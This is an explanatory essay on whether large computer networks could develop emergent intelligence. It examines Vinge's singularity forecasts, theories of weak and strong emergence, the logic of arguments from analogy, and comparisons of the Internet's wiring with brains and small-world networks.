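# Emergent Phenomena in Large Networks: How Far the Comparison with Brains and Evolution Holds

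## The question and the background it needs

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, listed four ways in which technology might soon create greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build intelligent computers, people might work so closely with their machines that the pair would count as superhuman, and biologists might find ways to improve the brain. The remaining possibility was that large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.

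Such an awakening would be an emergent phenomenon, meaning a behaviour that arises from how a system's parts interact and that no part has on its own. People usually look for one in the Internet, because it connects many millions of machines and people and no single party controls it. Vinge thought he could already see a small example in Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that predates the Web. In his view it had a "group mind", and he believed the computers of the day would break under their own complexity without the help Usenet gave system administrators.

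Some writers compare large networks of machines to networks of neurons, or their growth to the evolution of life, and apply what scientists know about brains and evolution to the machines. The *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly proposed in 2008 that all the computing devices connected online form a superorganism with emergent behaviours of its own, a hypothesis that homunculus (2008) shared on the forum MetaFilter in *The One Machine*. Related writers describe a global brain, a single thinking system made of people and computers. The novelist Brin (2025) discusses a recent proposal by Topher McDougal that Earth may grow an "emergent superconsciousness", and traces the idea to the Gaia hypothesis of the 1970s, which treats the biosphere as a single self-regulating organism.

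Others hold that very large networks can produce things with no precedent in evolutionary history. In this dispute, "unprecedented" means that the thing comes from a mechanism no earlier system had. A pandemic may surprise everybody and still have many precedents. A better candidate comes from Vinge, who imagined minds that communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech allows, so that pieces of one self could be copied and merged with another. No animal has ever shared part of its mind in that way. If a network depends on a mechanism like this, anyone who reasons about it from brains or evolution is relying on cases that lack that mechanism.

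### Networks, neurons and natural selection

The Internet consists of many separate networks whose machines follow common rules for passing data. The sender's machine cuts a message into small blocks called packets and writes the destination address on each. Machines called routers read the address and pass the packet to a neighbour nearer the destination, without needing a map of the whole Internet. Packets from one message can travel by different routes and arrive out of order, so the receiving machine puts them back in sequence and requests any missing ones again.

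The Web runs on top of the Internet. It consists of pages, stored on connected machines, that link to other pages. Anyone who writes a page can link to another without asking its owner. The Internet and the Web are two different networks, one of cables and routers and the other of links between documents, so a writer who compares "the network" with a brain has to choose between them.

A brain is a network of cells called neurons. Each neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called action potentials or spikes, along an output fibre, and the signal crosses to other neurons at junctions called synapses. John Horgan, in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special issue *The Singularity*, gave the usual rough figures of about 100 billion neurons, each linked to as many as 100,000 others. A spike lasts about a millisecond and looks much like any other, so the information must lie in how often neurons fire, in the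 exact timing, or in which of them fire together. Neuroscientists had not settled which when Horgan wrote. Synapses also form, strengthen, weaken and dissolve all the time.

Natural selection needs three conditions. The members of a population must differ from one another, offspring must inherit the differences, and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves. Suppose one bacterium in a million resists an antibiotic, and that in each generation exposed to it the resistant cells double in number while the others halve. The ratio of resistant cells to others quadruples each generation, so after ten generations the two kinds are about equal in number. If resistance were not inherited, it would be as rare in the eleventh generation as in the first. Biologists call the thing that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits the unit of selection, which here is the cell.

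### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published a short argument that machines might far outpace their makers. At the time he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than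 not that someone would build one before 2000. Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing one requires a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

Good's argument establishes a loop but not its speed, which depends on how much each round of design adds and how long it takes. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed this while debating Vinge's ideas on the Extropians mailing list. Eliezer Yudkowsky had offered an illustration in which computers as capable as people take two years to double computer speed. At the new speed the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that doubling time falls in proportion to the thinking devoted to hardware. He noted that the number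 of people working on computer hardware had grown for half a century without a matching fall in doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant to show what positive feedback does and did not think the scenario realistic as it stood.

Vinge took the loop from Good and added the claim that greater-than-human intelligence would drive change so fast that earlier models of the world would stop working. He called this point the technological singularity, and it does not require anything to become infinite. He suggested the word "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982, and the next year in *Omni* magazine he called the coming transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, *Singularity*). Vinge (2005) explained in a talk that he was borrowing from mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost,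 and from physics, where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to predict.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He still called that range reasonable in his 2003 notes, which were reprinted with *Technological Singularity* in *The Transhumanist Reader* (Vinge, 2013), and he held to it again in 2010.

The dates came from comparing computer hardware with brains. At a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of that power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, which could leave machines ten orders of magnitude short. Horgan's 2008 article includes the standard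 calculation. A quadrillion synapses, each handling ten spikes a second, perform ten quadrillion operations a second, a rate supercomputers passed in the early 2010s. In the same article, the neurobiologist Steven Rose objected that genetic and hormonal processes also compute, so the true figure may be many orders of magnitude larger.

Vinge came to think that the strongest argument against the singularity was that people might never learn to organise the parts, even with enough hardware. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under such a law, every thousandfold gain in hardware brings the same fixed improvement in software, and the loop that Good described never starts.

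### Vinge's search for a precedent

Vinge used hardware to estimate when the event would happen and evolution to describe what it would be like, and he changed that description several times.

Vinge's best analogy in 1993 rests on how fast solutions can be tested. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because the world has to try out each solution. Humans can run the trial in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speed would stand to humans as humans stand to other animals. On the mailing list, Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of the human brain, and that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that there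 might be a threshold, with the computers of 1998 still too weak to count. Either way, the speed at which a system can test ideas is only one of the things that determine the pace of progress.

Vinge used a different comparison for the Internet, the microbiologist Lynn Margulis's description of the biosphere as a data processor. He saw the growing network repeating her vision "at a million times greater speed", with millions of intelligent humans among its working parts. He did not explain how he arrived at the speed figure. The humans also make the Internet very different from Margulis's processor, which consists mostly of microbes, and microbes do not make plans. In the text he gave to NASA, Vinge wrote that the Internet might bring on the singularity before anything else did. The version for *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity* (1993), omits that clause, though he still judged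 the Internet to be advancing faster than the other projects he listed.

In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (1996), Vinge observed that many people feared the post-human era because they reasoned from the way humans treat animals. He proposed two gentler models, bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria pass genetic material to one another across a very wide range of types, so the losers of a contest often contribute to later solutions. He likened the whole kingdom to a library holding some four billion years of answers. Companies compete mainly through knowledge, which can survive the firm that held it, and they merge, split and change size in ways no bacterium can. A worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes might behave like both, with large minds forming to work on a hard problem and breaking up into smaller ones when the work was done.

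Vinge chose bacteria and corporations because in each the boundary between one self and another is weak, and he expected fast networks to weaken it for minds. He took comfort from bacteria, but they offer little to a reader who identifies with the cell, because genes last in the bacterial library while the cells that carried them die in enormous numbers. Vinge partly conceded this when he said that such a world would undermine the idea of a persistent self. Damien Sullivan drew a more deflating lesson from the corporate model during the 1998 debate. He argued that firms and markets already make things no single mind can grasp, so superhuman intelligence of this type has long existed and the singularity has in a sense already happened.

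Ten years later, Vinge's list of paths had grown to five, two of which were networks. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his definitions of both. In the Internet scenario, humanity with its networks, computers and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the Digital Gaia scenario, the network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects becomes that effective, with no special role for people. Vinge expected the Internet scenario to leave the most room for argument about whether anything had happened, and Digital Gaia to be harder to deny because the everyday world would become strange.

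The same essay contains his boldest use of evolution. He thought the transition could take only hours, partly because malicious programs spread so quickly and partly because early humans changed the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals did. A thousandfold speed-up would fit a decade of human work into less than four days, and a ten-thousandfold speed-up would fit it into about nine hours. But this assumes that every step speeds up equally, including building and testing physical things, and the rise of humans is not evidence for that.

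In 2010 Vinge changed precedents again. He told a conference on applied AI that the rise of humankind was still the most recent analogue, but that the Cambrian explosion might be closer to what was under way (Vinge, 2010). In that period, about half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex animals appeared over some millions of years. Vinge now thought that several of his paths might succeed at once and produce many kinds of mind within decades, whereas the rise of humans suggests one winner that dominates the rest. He saw that the outcome would depend on whether the first arrivals blocked the others, and he asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era. He had no answer, and thought that finding or creating one might matter more than anything else to long-term optimism.

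### Precedents for an event that breaks models

Vinge consistently drew on evolutionary history, while also holding that the singularity is a point where "our old models must be discarded". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in a collection of early predictions about the Internet, he said that the closest analogy is the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom, and that beyond the singularity things are completely unknowable.

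The claims are compatible if the analogy is only meant to show that models can fail. An observer could not have predicted from the earlier history of animals what humans were about to do, so the rise of humans is a precedent for being unable to predict. The precedent is weak, because Vinge could name only a handful of comparable events, including the beginning of life. He separated the questions along these lines in 2010, when he thought people knew no more about the world after the singularity than they had in 1993 but considered the run-up easier to study.

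He had also weakened "unknowable" by then. Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge said that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which leaves room for partial knowledge. Finney had illustrated such knowledge with insects, which people often use to argue that humans could no more understand a superhuman mind than an insect understands humans. A butterfly's instinct to avoid large animals serves it well against people, and lice and cockroaches do better still. Creatures can get right the few facts about a greater intelligence that matter to them while missing nearly everything else. Vinge said this milder view had become more plausible to him, though his intuition still favoured the strong one.

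Some of Vinge's forecasts need more than the milder view provides. In 1996 he described how post-human minds would compete, cooperate and dissolve. In a 2012 talk on *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, he granted that first movers in biology had done terrible things to their potential competitors, but said he did not expect this to happen again. He thought the first mover would probably be humans plus the Internet, which, being human, would be in a position to guide the machines that followed. Setting the biological precedent aside is legitimate if the new case really is different, but it means that his forecast did not rest on that precedent.

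The copying and merging of selves shows the difficulty most clearly. In 1993 Vinge offered it as a sign of how strange the new era would be. By 1996 he had found a precedent for it in bacteria, about four billion years ago. Whether cells swapping genes are a precedent for minds swapping thoughts depends on how similar the two mechanisms must be for the comparison to hold, and he left that open.

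## What emergence, novelty and analogy mean

Writers on large networks use both "emergent" and "precedent" loosely. "Emergent" can mean anything from "surprising" to "beyond the reach of physics". A claim that the Internet will produce something new, or develop as a brain did, is hard to test until its author defines these terms.

### Emergence

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could therefore reconstruct the universe from them, because "entirely new properties appear" at each level of complexity. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen atom slips through the base and back about 30 billion times a second, so over time the molecule favours neither side. Similar molecules with heavier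 atoms turn inside out far more slowly, and a sugar molecule of about forty atoms never does. The same laws govern all these molecules, but a chemist who works with sugar has to treat its left- or right-handed shape as permanent.

Anderson's claim is about what people can work out. He said physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before anyone explained it. He also warned that the way complexity arises in physics and chemistry may have no useful parallel in biology and culture.

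The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a test for emergence in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A property of a whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, which means working out what every part does, step by step. If a formula gives the answer directly, the property is "resultant". The test does not depend on how fast anyone can calculate, since even an imaginary, enormously fast calculator would have to go through the steps. It also does not depend on what people know. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau points out that if a new Newton found a short cut for some property, people would learn that the property had never been weakly emergent.

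The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from the truths about its parts, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could still not deduce what it is like to see red, so nature must contain further laws that connect brain states with experience. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that its defenders kept citing the same papers from decades earlier. Chalmers also uses "weak emergence" more loosely than Bedau, for anything unexpected given the rules for the parts. Bedau's version is more useful for forecasting because it does not depend on the observer.

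The usual test case is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells: a row of three, a fourth directly above the right-hand end, and a fifth diagonally up and to the left of the fourth. In the first step two of the five die, because each has only one live neighbour, and two new cells come alive, because each has three. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. The rule is the same everywhere, so on an otherwise empty grid the glider moves *n* cells along the diagonal in 4*n* steps. This formula gives its position after four million steps without computing the steps in between, so the motion of a lone glider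 is resultant.

It is much harder to tell whether a glider will appear at all. Bedau ran the game from random starting patterns. In one run a glider was emerging by step 26, and in another none had appeared by step 115. For most starting patterns, he argues, nobody can know whether one will appear without running the game. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows wildly, produces gliders and settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau counts this as weakly emergent because nobody knows a short cut for predicting it, though one may exist. None of this behavior is strongly emergent, because everything that happens on the grid follows from the rule and the starting cells.

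The pressure of a gas is also a property that no single molecule has, but it can be calculated by a short cut. If *N* molecules of mass *m* move around in a box of side *L*, a molecule that crosses the box at speed *v* hits the right-hand wall once every 2*L*/*v* seconds and gives it a push of 2*mv* each time, so its average force on the wall is *mv*²/*L*. Adding up these forces, dividing by the wall's area, and allowing for motion in three dimensions with no favoured direction gives a pressure of *Nm*/(3*V*) times the average squared speed, where *V* is the volume of the box. Air has a density (*Nm*/*V*) of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and its molecules move at about 500 metres per second, so its pressure is about 1.2 × 500² / 3 = 100,000 pascals, which is ordinary atmospheric pressure. Because this short cut exists, pressure is resultant on Bedau's test.

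Averaging works for the gas because the molecules are nearly independent of one another. It gives the wrong answer for the Game of Life. If each cell were alive with probability *p*, independently of its neighbours, the share of live cells at the next step would be 28*p*³(1 − *p*)⁵(3 − *p*). Starting with half the cells alive, that share settles at about 37 per cent. Real runs on large grids settle at about 3 per cent, because live cells end up in small clusters, so their states are not independent.

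*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) reports a failure of this kind. A model built up from the individual cells mispredicts large-scale properties, while models fitted afterwards to simulation data predict them correctly. But the model that failed was a shortcut, and the simulation itself derives the correct values from the rule, so the result does not show strong emergence in Chalmers's sense.

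*A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, by Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, starts from Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Conway proved that Game of Life patterns can act as a general-purpose computer, so no procedure can tell for every pattern whether it will ever settle down. These proofs concern questions with no time limit, but a forecast about a network usually covers a limited period. Anyone can find out whether a pattern has settled by step 10,000 by running it for 10,000 steps.

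### Why claims about networks concern weak emergence

People wrote the rules that routers and programs follow. A big enough simulation, fed with everything users did, would in principle reproduce the Internet's congestion, crashes and spread of rumours. Chalmers repeats an example from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, a shared computer that becomes overloaded at around 35 users. No programmer wrote that limit into the operating system, but it follows from how the system works. On Chalmers's view, the users' behaviour could also be deduced in principle, because a being that knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the facts of economics too.

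Strong emergence therefore matters only to claims that a network has experiences. It does not matter to Vinge's "wake up", which was about intelligence, or to the abilities that some researchers have seen appear abruptly as AI models grow, because both concern what a network can do.

Weakly emergent behaviour can still follow reliable laws. Bedau changed Conway's rule so that cells needed exactly three live neighbours to survive as well as to be born, and every starting pattern quickly shrank to a few still or blinking remnants. When he changed both numbers to two, nearly every starting pattern spread into endless chaos. He learned both laws by watching many runs. In Conway's original game he found no typical outcome, and changing a single cell could change the whole outcome.

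One can measure whether a large-scale law exists, at least in a model. Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, propose comparing two ways of predicting a system's next state. One applies the detailed rules to all the parts and then summarises the result. The other summarises the parts first and then applies a large-scale rule to the summary. If the two results always agree, the large-scale description is sufficient without the detail. The more they differ, the more a forecaster needs the detail. They offer this as a tool for engineers who design swarms and groups of AI agents, and do not decide whether strong emergence is possible.

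There is only one Internet, and no one can run it a thousand times from different starting points to see what usually happens. Brains and evolving populations are attractive comparisons partly because they seem to provide the repeated cases that the Internet lacks.

### Four senses of "novel"

Something may be novel only in the sense that it surprises an observer. In notes he wrote as a graduate student in 1990, Chalmers called emergence "a psychological property" because it depends partly on what an observer finds hard to deduce. This kind of novelty fades with familiarity, so gliders in the Game of Life no longer surprise anyone who has read about them.

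A property can also be novel in the sense that the parts lack it. Water is fluid, for example, but no single water molecule is. Bedau calls this nominal emergence, and it is extremely common. Chalmers notes that file cabinets and decks of cards have many emergent properties by this definition. The Internet does things no single computer can do, but that alone does not set it apart from these ordinary objects.

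In the dispute over networks, "unprecedented" means, more strictly, that the mechanism itself is new. Some writers use it still more strictly, to mean that nobody could have foreseen the phenomenon even with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power. Strong emergence would make a phenomenon unforeseeable in this way. So would pure chance, because a simulation of a system with chance events needs the outcomes of those events as input.

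These senses do not always apply together. A new strain of influenza, for example, is unpredictable in detail but has many precedents. Nobody can say for certain which strain will dominate next winter. Experts have to choose the vaccine strains months ahead, and they sometimes choose badly, as they did for the northern winter of 2014–15. Yet the virus changes by well-known mechanisms. Its surface proteins mutate, and occasionally two viruses in the same host exchange whole gene segments.

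The first nuclear explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945, was the reverse. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had calculated in 1940 that a small lump of uranium-235 could make a bomb, though they greatly underestimated the amount needed. Physicists expected an explosion because they had measured how atoms split and how many neutrons each splitting released, not because anything similar had happened before. Whether it had a precedent depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. About two billion years ago, uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon sustained a slow nuclear chain reaction. That is a precedent for the chain reaction but not for an explosion, and it would have misled anyone who used it to estimate the bomb's force.

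Biologists have argued about similar cases for decades. In 1991 Gerd Müller and Günter Wagner defined a novelty as a structure that has no counterpart in the ancestral species and does not repeat another part of the same body, as one rib repeats the next. By this definition, an additional bone with no ancestral counterpart is a novelty, but a longer bone is only variation. Peterson and Müller (2016), in *Phenotypic Novelty in EvoDevo*, also count new body plans as novelties, along with features that become distinct because variation has taken a direction that was not possible before. They argue that novelties can come from different mechanisms than gradual change does, such as thresholds in embryonic development, so adding up small changes would not lead to them. If they are right, a forecaster who extends a trend can miss a novelty even when every measurement of the trend is correct.

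Not all biologists accept such a sharp line. *Conceptualizing evolutionary novelty* describes a continuum between slightly altered features and new ones, with different biologists drawing the line where they see fit. Biologists also disagree about what must be new. *Another Story of O* explains that some definitions require new functions, such as vision or flight, while others require new body parts. A network could easily count as novel under one kind of definition and not the other.

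The biologists' term is also weaker than "unprecedented", because it requires only that a species' own ancestors lacked the trait. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved eyes with lenses separately. The lens eye was new in both lineages, but it was unprecedented only in the one that evolved it first. A network is unprecedented only if its mechanism is missing from every lineage.

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman described novelty in terms of the "adjacent possible", which is everything one step away from what already exists. In chemistry, it is the set of molecules that do not yet exist but that a single reaction between existing molecules could produce. Each new molecule brings others within reach, so the set keeps expanding. A hundred kinds of molecule form 4,950 pairs that might react, and a thousand kinds form 499,500. The idea also applies to technology, where people had to connect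 computers before they could link documents stored on them.

Kauffman also argued that nobody can list the adjacent possible of living things in advance. His standard example is the swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that keeps a fish at a steady depth, which evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. In his view, no observer of those lungs could have listed every function they might evolve, and without a complete list of outcomes, nobody can give each a probability. This is a reason to expect surprises, but it does not make the swim bladder unprecedented, since ordinary natural selection produced it. A forecaster can also estimate the chance of one outcome without listing the others. And because everything in the adjacent possible is one step from something that exists, each new thing has close relatives that a forecaster can study.

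### How an argument from analogy works

Frisch and Peierls did not need a precedent because they understood the mechanism. When people do not understand a mechanism well enough, they often reason from a similar case. Paul Bartha reviews how such arguments work in *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). The arguer starts with a familiar source and a less familiar target that share some features, and infers that a further feature of the source probably or plausibly belongs to the target too.

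The known similarities between source and target are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, and predictions always come from these features. The philosopher Mary Hesse pictured source and target as two columns, with similarities linking the columns and causal relations linking the features within each. In her view, an analogy supports a prediction only if the shared features are causally related to the predicted feature in the source, and the target is not known to lack any essential feature of the source.

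Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge an analogy. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. Yet life was probably more likely then, because cold hinders life. The planet's present cold makes it more like Antarctica but counts against the conclusion. Similarly, a network might share many features with a brain that are irrelevant to thinking or hinder it.

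An analogy does not need surface likeness either. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines one as the same system of relations holding among different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. Someone who objects that cables are not nerves must therefore also show that the difference affects a relation on which the prediction depends.

Bartha thinks Hesse's conditions are on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve likenesses between lightning and laboratory electricity, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and the ability to melt metal. He predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning, as they attract laboratory electricity, and proposed an experiment to test this. He knew of no cause linking the twelve likenesses to the attraction. Bartha therefore asks for a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the predicted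 one, but the connection may be causal, statistical or even mathematical. He also asks for reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. No known critical difference may rule it out, and which differences are critical depends on the prediction.

The comparison of light with sound led to a correct prediction because both are waves, and waves add. When two sound waves meet, they reinforce each other where crest meets crest and cancel where crest meets trough. Early in the nineteenth century, Thomas Young reasoned that if light was a wave, two beams of light should do the same. Light that passes through two narrow slits does produce alternating bright and dark bands on a screen. The spacing of the bands is the wavelength times the distance to the screen, divided by the distance between the slits, so green light makes bands about a millimetre apart when the slits are half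 a millimetre apart and the screen is a metre away. Waves add whatever they are made of, so the prediction did not require light to resemble sound in any other way.

Sound needs something to travel through, which is why a bell in a jar falls silent as a pump removes the air. Physicists also inferred from the likeness between sound and light that light must travel through a substance, the ether, which would have to fill all of space. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether. They expected the bands of light in their instrument to shift by about 0.4 of a band's width, but the shift they found was less than a twentieth of that. Sound needs a medium because it is a movement of matter, but light is a changing pattern of electric and magnetic fields, which can exist in empty space. Einstein's theory of relativity, published in 1905, did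 not need the ether.

Sound really does depend on a medium. Young's bands showed that light was a wave, but they did not show that it was a movement of matter, and the case for the ether depended on that. A known difference between light and sound also gave reason for caution. Light can be polarised, meaning that its vibration can keep to one direction across the beam, and sound in air cannot. Many physicists responded by treating the ether as an elastic solid, which preserved the analogy but made the ether a stranger substance.

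An analogy with sound misled physicists again in the nineteenth century. Atoms of each element give off light only at certain frequencies, and some researchers supposed that atoms vibrated like tuning forks. They searched for sets of frequencies that fitted that pattern until quantum theory explained the frequencies quite differently. Bartha also cites the danger that a misleading analogy can survive because researchers come to construct data to fit it.

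An analogy may also suggest an idea without being evidence for it. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones. The phrase "global brain", for example, could help people think about the Internet even if it implied nothing about the Internet's future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes showing that an idea deserves investigation from giving it a degree of probability. Franklin only had to show that his idea deserved investigation to justify an experiment, but someone who dates the singularity by comparing computers with brains has to give that date some degree of probability, which is much harder to do with an analogy.

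The philosopher of science John Norton holds that no general rule makes analogies work, and that each depends on particular facts about the two things compared, which people have to establish case by case. If he is right, "Is the Internet like a brain?" has no single answer, just as "Is light like sound?" had none. Evidence can settle which causal relations carry over from brains and evolution to a given network, and for which predictions. Someone who expects a network to learn because brains do would have to name what makes brains learn, such as synapses that change with use, and check whether the network's links change in a similar way. Calling the network unprecedented would require naming a mechanism that no brain or evolving population has had, and showing that the prediction depends on it.

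## Whether the Internet is built and behaves like a brain

Terry Sejnowski and Kevin Kelly have both compared the Internet to a brain in enough detail for other people to check the comparison. Sejnowski is a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, and Kelly is the *Wired* editor who described the world's connected computers as a superorganism.

In *When will the Internet become aware of itself?* (2006), Sejnowski first compared the Internet's capacity with the brain's. He estimated that all the neurons in the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, could send about a trillion bits a second, roughly what the Internet's main long-distance links could carry. He also estimated that there are about a billion synapses under each square millimetre of cortex, or a hundred trillion in all. At one byte (eight bits) per synapse, the cortex would store about 10¹⁵ bits, comparable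 to all the data then on the Internet. He expected the Internet to pass the brain on both measures by 2015.

Sejnowski, writing in *Times Higher Education*, also compared the structure of the brain and the Internet. Two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex have about a one-in-a-hundred chance of a direct connection, and two distant ones about one in a million. Signals between distant regions therefore pass through intermediate areas, which he likened to the hubs that packets pass through on the Internet. Distant groups of neurons seem to exchange information best when they fire in step for a few hundred milliseconds, so the cortex might also send its messages in something like packets. He thought the Internet had outgrown its inventors' plans because it regulates itself, choosing routes according to traffic. He also noted that its traffic rises and falls with the sun.

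Kelly, in *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, wanted a hypothesis that evidence could refute, so he divided it into four levels and made a prediction for each. At the first level, people have only built a worldwide cluster of machines that shows large-scale behaviour. Kelly predicted that it would keep growing, that data would flow around it in daily patterns, and that its power use per kilogram would approach that of living things. At the second level, the superorganism is autonomous, meaning that it repairs, defends, maintains or improves itself, or controls its own goals. He predicted more feedback loops that stabilise traffic, more automatic traffic management and more "scale-invariant" patterns within a decade. At the third level, the superorganism is smart and would also pursue energy, money and safety as a clever animal does, so he expected the big online services to learn more languages,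 handle more money and become harder to turn off. The fourth level is consciousness. He guessed that the machines had passed through the first two levels and were entering the third.

Several of these predictions could come true without supporting the hypothesis. A 10-kilogram television that draws 50 watts uses 5 watts per kilogram, which is within the range of 1 to 10 that Kelly gives for resting cells. Google and Amazon later handled more languages and more money, but companies that hire engineers and seek profit would do that anyway.

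Sejnowski's capacity figures are just as uninformative. His hundred trillion bytes would now fit on four large hard disks. The match in bandwidth was also temporary, because the Internet kept growing. He and Simon Laughlin had already made the same comparison with the Internet of 2002, according to the Salk Institute's *Salk Researcher Provides New View on How the Brain Functions* (2003). His claim about routes is also too strong. Routers do steer packets around a broken link without human help, but most do not move traffic off a link just because it is busy. The wiring of the two networks and the way signals move through them are better tests of the comparison.

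### Short paths and tight clusters

Network scientists treat any such system as a set of nodes joined by links, and they describe much of its shape with two numbers, path length and clustering. Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. A node's clustering is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are directly linked. A neuron with 14 neighbours has 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs of neighbours. If 25 of those pairs are directly linked, its clustering is 25/91, or about 0.27. The network's clustering is the average over all its nodes.

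In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, then at Cornell University, showed that a network can easily combine high clustering with short paths. They simulated a ring of 1,000 nodes, each joined to its 10 nearest neighbours. The average path between two nodes on this ring is about 50 steps, and clustering is about 0.67. Reconnecting every link to a random node shortens the average path to about 3 steps but also reduces clustering to about 0.01. Reconnecting only one link in a hundred cut the path length by well over half and left clustering almost unchanged, because a single long link brings two neighbourhoods closer together, while removing it from its old place breaks up only a few triangles.

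Watts and Strogatz used the term small world for a network with both high clustering and short paths between nodes. They found three real examples: the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the power grid of the western United States, and a network of film actors in which a link means that two actors appeared in the same film. They compared each one with a random network that had the same number of nodes and links. The worm was then the only animal whose nervous system had been completely mapped.

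| Network | Nodes | Average links per node | Path length | Path length if random | Clustering | Clustering if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film actors | 225,226 | 61 | 3.65 | 2.99 | 0.79 | 0.00027 |
| Power grid, western United States | 4,941 | 2.67 | 18.7 | 12.4 | 0.080 | 0.005 |
| Neurons of *C. elegans* | 282 | 14 | 2.65 | 2.25 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

All three networks have paths only somewhat longer than those in the random networks, but their clustering is about 6 times as high for the worm's nervous system, 16 times for the power grid and nearly 3,000 times for the actors. The nervous system differs least from its random counterpart, so small-world wiring is not a sign that a network is like a brain.

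In the same simulations, a few long links allowed a less contagious disease to reach half the population and made disease spread faster. Small-world wiring therefore helps to predict how quickly a signal, a virus or a rumour could travel through a network, but not what the nodes do with the signal.

Dutta, Ray and Clauset (2026) later examined 254 social, biological, informational and technological networks, with about ten to ten million nodes, in *Scaling laws in empirical networks*. They found the small-world pattern of short paths and substantial clustering in all four groups. Going from a thousand nodes to a million adds about four steps to the average path in the biological networks and about half a step in the technological ones, although the technological estimate is so uncertain that the true increase could be zero.

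Dutta and colleagues also compared each network with 50 artificial ones that kept each node's number of links but placed the links at random. These shuffled networks reproduced most of how path length and clustering change with size. Adding the real network's division into communities brought them closer still. A process that takes no account of a network's function, such as thinking, can therefore generate much of its large-scale shape.

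### Hubs and the cost of wiring

The shuffled networks kept only the originals' unequal distribution of links. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that the share of nodes with *k* links fell as a power of *k* in three networks of different kinds (Holme, 2019, *Rare and everywhere*). If the power is 3, nodes with 20 links are an eighth as common as nodes with 10, and nodes with 200 are an eighth as common as nodes with 100. The ratio is the same at every scale, so network scientists call these networks scale-free. They contain a few hubs with very many links.

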